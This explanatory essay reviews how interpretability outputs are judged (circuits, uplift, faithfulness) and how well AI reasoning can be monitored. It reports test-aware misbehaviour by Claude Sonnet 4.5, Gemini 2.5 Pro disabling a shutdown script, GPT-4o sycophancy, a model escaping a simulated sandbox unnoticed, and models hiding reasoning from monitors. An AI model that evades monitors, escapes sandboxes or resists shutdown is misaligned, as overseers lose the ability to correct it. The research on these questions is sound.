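An explanation of a model's internals should help to predict what the model does on inputs it has never seen. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, and every invalid string failed both conditions, so a model could learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. A model's answer on a string such as ")(" shows which rule it learned, because the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong.

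The researchers examined the models' attention only on familiar strings. In some heads, how much attention a position received depended on whether closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones by that point, which is the information needed to check nesting. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Adding the attention patterns to the models' training settings predicted this better than the settings alone. This resembles uplift over a baseline, although no consumer model used the patterns.

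Li and colleagues then ablated these patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to positions where the nesting has failed. After the ablation, models with these heads followed the nesting rule less often on the unfamiliar strings, as expected. *Sign-matching* heads attend to different positions depending on how the string ends. Models with these heads followed the rule more often after the ablation. The attention of sign-matching heads therefore makes models follow the rule less often, even though having such a head predicts that a model will follow it.

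The experiment also shows that a researcher who ablates a component only on familiar inputs could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). However, the predictions relied on correlations across hundreds of models trained on the same task, which an auditor with a single large model doesn't have.

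### When the two kinds of test disagree

An output can pass an intervention test, a prediction test, both or neither:

| | Helps to predict the target | Gives little help |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the intervention test** | A small circuit for counting brackets | An IOI circuit with 61 attention heads |
| **Fails the intervention test** | Sign-matching heads, described as the cause of the nesting rule | A random selection of edges |

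*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the bracket-counting circuit. The researchers trained models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero. One model uses a circuit of seven nodes and four edges to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. In ablation tests on the paper's set of tasks, such circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

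Averaging over more text weakens the signal, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers were the readers here, and they spent about a day on each circuit. Nobody has measured how much the circuit would help a consumer model.

An ordinary search in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) found a 61-head circuit that is faithful but hard to use, and 36 of its heads have no documented role. Large circuits are also harder to test further. A researcher can check all 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit to see whether a smaller one would suffice, but a 400-edge circuit has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, too many to check. A model reader has similar trouble with long circuits, and the circuit lists in *Pando* did not help its consumers.

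Senthil Kumar addresses this by retraining the model slightly while removing edges, so that it learns to produce the same outputs through fewer connections. This reduced the IOI circuit to 24 heads, 17 of them with documented roles. The smaller circuit belongs to an altered model, so it may not show how the original works. Still, in 10 of 11 comparisons, retrained circuits predicted the original model's mistakes better than ordinary circuits with the same number of edges.

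Intervention shows that the description of the sign-matching heads is false, although the description would pass a prediction test alone. A prediction test with a baseline can show that a reader can't use a circuit even though the circuit is faithful. Random edges fail both tests because their CMD on the benchmark is about 0.7 and a list of them contains no information about the target's behaviour.

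Ablation also misses circuits that have the right components but the wrong descriptions of them. To detect this error, a researcher needs either a targeted swap, as in the example of the carried one, or new inputs on which the right and wrong descriptions predict different answers.

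## Should usefulness to a model be the measure?

Anyone who judges interpretability outputs has to decide how much usefulness should count, because a circuit can be faithful without helping anyone and a false description can raise a consumer model's score. Researchers have argued about this openly since 2025, although most have had human users in mind.

### Judging work by tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to try to produce a near-complete account of how neural networks compute. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why it stopped. The team now starts each focused project from a *North Star*, a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as finding hidden aims in powerful future systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so the team also picks a *proxy task* with a checkable result on today's models, such as extracting an aim that other researchers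 have planted. A proxy task is good only if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't examine the model's internals.

This advice comes partly from the team's own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features, but it could not say what a somewhat smaller error would allow anyone to do. It learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as whether a model recognises a person or place as one it can recall facts about.

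Google DeepMind takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's safety tests, because it recognised them as tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and used it to suppress this recognition. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, and the researchers needed only a partial understanding of the model. The result needs checking, because the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so cause the misbehaviour itself. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened.

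*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar standard across the whole field. They call work actionable if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability research, and they grade it on how precisely it specifies the action and how much evidence shows that the action works. They also object to comparing interpretability tools only with one another. If someone uses SAEs to make a model refuse harmful requests, the result should beat a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning.

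Neither proposal judges outputs only by how much they help a model. Orgad and colleagues define actions as decisions people make, and they treat faithfulness and understandability as separate criteria. In the Sonnet example, no consumer read anything. A test with a consumer model would be one of many kinds of proxy task.

Both proposals also leave room for research without an immediate use. Google DeepMind accepts exploratory projects driven by curiosity, but recommends a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which the researcher looks for a task that confirms the insight. Correctly predicting the effect of one intervention is enough to confirm it. The team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", but would also judge its progress by results on tasks. Orgad and colleagues are more permissive, and consider exploratory work essential even when it leads to no recommended action.

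### Losing on both counts

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that this compromise gets the worst of both approaches. Working with a model's internals takes a lot of time and resources, and researchers who follow the pragmatic standard then compare the results with those of black-box methods that avoid that work. They drop whatever scores worse, even if it taught them something about the model. Eventually they count only better scores as progress. Yogesh would rather researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

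The post uses NLAs as its example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, so NLAs don't explain mechanisms. They can also describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain, which makes them risky monitors. But NLAs helped agents in one auditing game, so they haven't entirely failed as practical tools.

Yogesh is right that white-box tools often do worse than simpler ones, as they did on *AuditBench*. A pragmatist can reply that this is worth knowing. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, and found an answer without examining the model's activations. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown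 had priority, the model always complied.

The claim that pursuing scores displaces work on understanding is harder to assess, because Yogesh offers no evidence that this is happening across the field. The DeepMind team believes most researchers still prefer curiosity-driven work. It also disputes the division between scores and understanding, since a task can test understanding directly. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. But a task tests understanding only if a false explanation would fail it, and many prediction tasks don't meet that condition.

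A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post objects to asking researchers to name a use for their work in advance, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of this research the field needs.

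The DeepMind team also describes a project that the team's own time limit might have ended. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They had no task until they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They could then test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team attributes such successes partly to good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers can count on either.

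### Theories that pay off later

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that theory is useful in the long run. He compares AI without scientific theories to epidemiology without genetics, and holds that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to show what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a better one. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, helped researchers improve state-space models, a rival to the transformer.

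Potts's examples are all successes, and he doesn't count the theories that led nowhere. He also includes informal analysis of how networks behave, which makes examples easier to find. Every example ended in a measurable improvement, so each would eventually have met the standard Orgad and colleagues propose.

Potts admits he has no such example for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it with further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 later that year is arguably the kind of example he lacked, but it came from a simple vector rather than a deep theory.

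Gao, the first author of the study of weight-sparse transformers with the bracket-counting circuit, also wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives two reasons to pursue full understanding now. First, behaviour alone may not distinguish between rival hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. A proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Second, a safety method nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change.

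A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone can reach this goal. A person can't hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and even one fully reliable answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Ablation makes this harder because other components sometimes compensate for the one removed. The commenter still wants such research to continue, partly because it may apply better to future systems very different from today's.

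### Waiting for a better consumer

A similar long-term argument applies to uplift. GPT-5.1 gained nothing from the long circuit lists in *Pando*, but a later model might. Google DeepMind's companion post on research areas describes interpretability agents as "the worst they will ever be". A benchmark based on today's models could therefore reject outputs that models will soon be able to use.

Better consumers also need less help, however. Suppose two consumers try to predict a target's answers, and each gets either a short explanation or a full circuit:

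| Accuracy | Today's consumer | Better consumer |
|---|---|---|
| No output | 60% | 85% |
| Short explanation | 72% | 86% |
| Full circuit | 60% | 93% |

Today the explanation's uplift is 12 points and the circuit's is zero. For the better consumer, the explanation adds one point and the circuit adds eight, so a researcher who kept only the explanation would have made a mistake. But today's results would be the same if the better consumer had scored 85% with the circuit, so we can't tell from zero uplift now whether the circuit will help a better consumer later.

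Researchers can test whether weaker consumers are failing to extract something from an output by giving the same output to several consumers of increasing ability. If they are, uplift should rise with ability. So far, it mostly has not. Stronger consumers gained less from models' explanations of their own answers, and activation-reading tools gave even the strongest consumers no uplift on CHIVE. This test would be most useful for circuits, because *Pando* tried them with only one pair of consumers.

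It also helps to check whether an output contains the relevant information at all. In *Pando*, the per-field SAE numbers were no better than chance, so even a more capable reader could not have used them, although the full outputs may contain more information. Without such a check, someone could defend any useless output by saying that a future model might be able to use it.

Gao's preferred measures depend less on what a reader can do with an output. One of them, like the stricter test that Bills and colleagues proposed for neuron labels, puts simulated activations into the network. But Gao reports that the strongest measures of this type give every existing method a score of exactly zero. These scores show that existing methods fall far short, but researchers can't yet use the measures to determine which of two outputs is better.

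Future consumers will face harder targets, too. An auditor far more capable than today's may still be weaker than the system it has to audit, and testing strong consumers only on small, old targets would miss that problem. To imitate this gap, Google DeepMind suggests forbidding researchers to read the target's outputs themselves and letting them show those outputs only to a weaker model.

### Whether people need to understand

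Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, value human understanding for its own sake. They want the target model itself to teach the user how it behaves. Over a long conversation, it would work out what the user knows and where they are confused, and adapt its explanations to them. They fear that without this, people will fall further and further behind the systems they use. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team behind the pragmatic proposal, is one of the paper's five authors, so at least one person considers the two positions compatible.

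They imagine a chess program that explains one of its own strategies to a strong player, sets puzzles to find gaps in the player's understanding, and answers questions. A researcher then shows the player new positions and measures how well the player predicts where the program would identify that strategy. This is a simulatability test with a person as the reader. Where no correct answer is available, the researcher can check whether the player's rating improves.

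Language models could stand in for the player while researchers develop the method, but Kim and colleagues still want final results from people. Conversations are also hard to compare because they vary, and they don't automatically leave a record that others can criticise. The proposed remedy is for the model to write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting.

The approach depends on the cooperation of the model being studied. Kim and colleagues accept that inspecting the internals directly may suit high-stakes safety work better, since a deceptive model could mislead its user. They suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while changing its activations, then looking for contradictions between its answers and what the changes reveal.

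Model auditors can read outputs that no person would finish and repeat an investigation thousands of times. Google DeepMind's companion post recommends automating interpretability now, so that it can keep pace if AI research speeds up. But if outputs are useful only to models, people can't notice mistakes by reading them. The private codes in Dingeto's small NLAs and the hidden predictor behind HingeEBM's readable equation both scored well with a model reader. Someone also still has to know that the model doing the auditing is reliable.

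Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, proposes a middle course in which researchers would train an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of the target model's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention, and require its findings to take a form that people can inspect. In the working example, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2026), an encoder network compresses the target's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder network answers questions about the target's behaviour from that list alone.

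This design keeps the list short, but the list can still be misleading. If the encoder and decoder learn together, they could use a concept in a way its name doesn't suggest, as an NLA's two halves can. Steinhardt suggests rewarding the assistant for how well a person does with its answers, and using a language model to approximate the person. Actual people would have to confirm the result from time to time, since a model can use clues that people would miss.

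### As written reasoning becomes a poorer guide

The baseline in all these comparisons is also changing. In the Gemini case, reading the chain of thought was enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

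A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

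Watching what a model does is not a complete substitute. The institute asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models did so in less than 15%. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

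OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor could catch a model.

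Evidence from inside a model becomes more valuable as these outside sources weaken. A tool's uplift could rise even if the tool hasn't improved, because the consumer does worse without it. But needing these tools more doesn't make them more accurate. Internal evidence can replace written reasoning only where someone has checked that evidence.

### Where the sides part

No one in this debate denies that an idea can prove useful long after it is proposed. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's MLP blocks work like a key-value memory. Orgad and colleagues classify this as work that recommended no specific action, yet it led others to methods for editing a model's knowledge. The two sides disagree about what should justify continuing such a project in the meantime. Kim and colleagues count better human understanding as a result in itself. Potts and Gao expect a later benefit,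 while the DeepMind team wants at least one confirmed prediction before it invests much more time. None of them provides a record of how often such ideas eventually proved useful and how long they took, which would help settle the disagreement.

Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, whereas the DeepMind team thinks the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current ones, at least if they arrive soon. If Gao is right, uplift on a current target is weak evidence about a future one, but a circuit from a current model is also weak evidence unless it reveals something general.

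Even the DeepMind team has doubts about some proxies. In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, the investigators had a dataset with a few obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the winning methods amounted to an elaborate search. For models that reason in vectors instead of words, the team thinks it is usually best to wait for better test cases. The case for CHIVE is that failure on checkable causes should lower trust in uncheckable ones, which also depends on the two kinds of causes being similar.

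Finally, the right reader depends on who has to act. A developer who uses an agent to find a bug can test the repair and may never need to understand the agent's evidence. But if a model has put a security hole in important monitoring code, its developer must decide whether the model was scheming or confused. Google DeepMind's companion post points out that serious action would then require evidence strong enough to convince other people. Those people don't necessarily have to read the activations themselves. A regulator who can't follow a circuit can still ask the auditor which change should alter the model's behaviour, and watch someone make that change.
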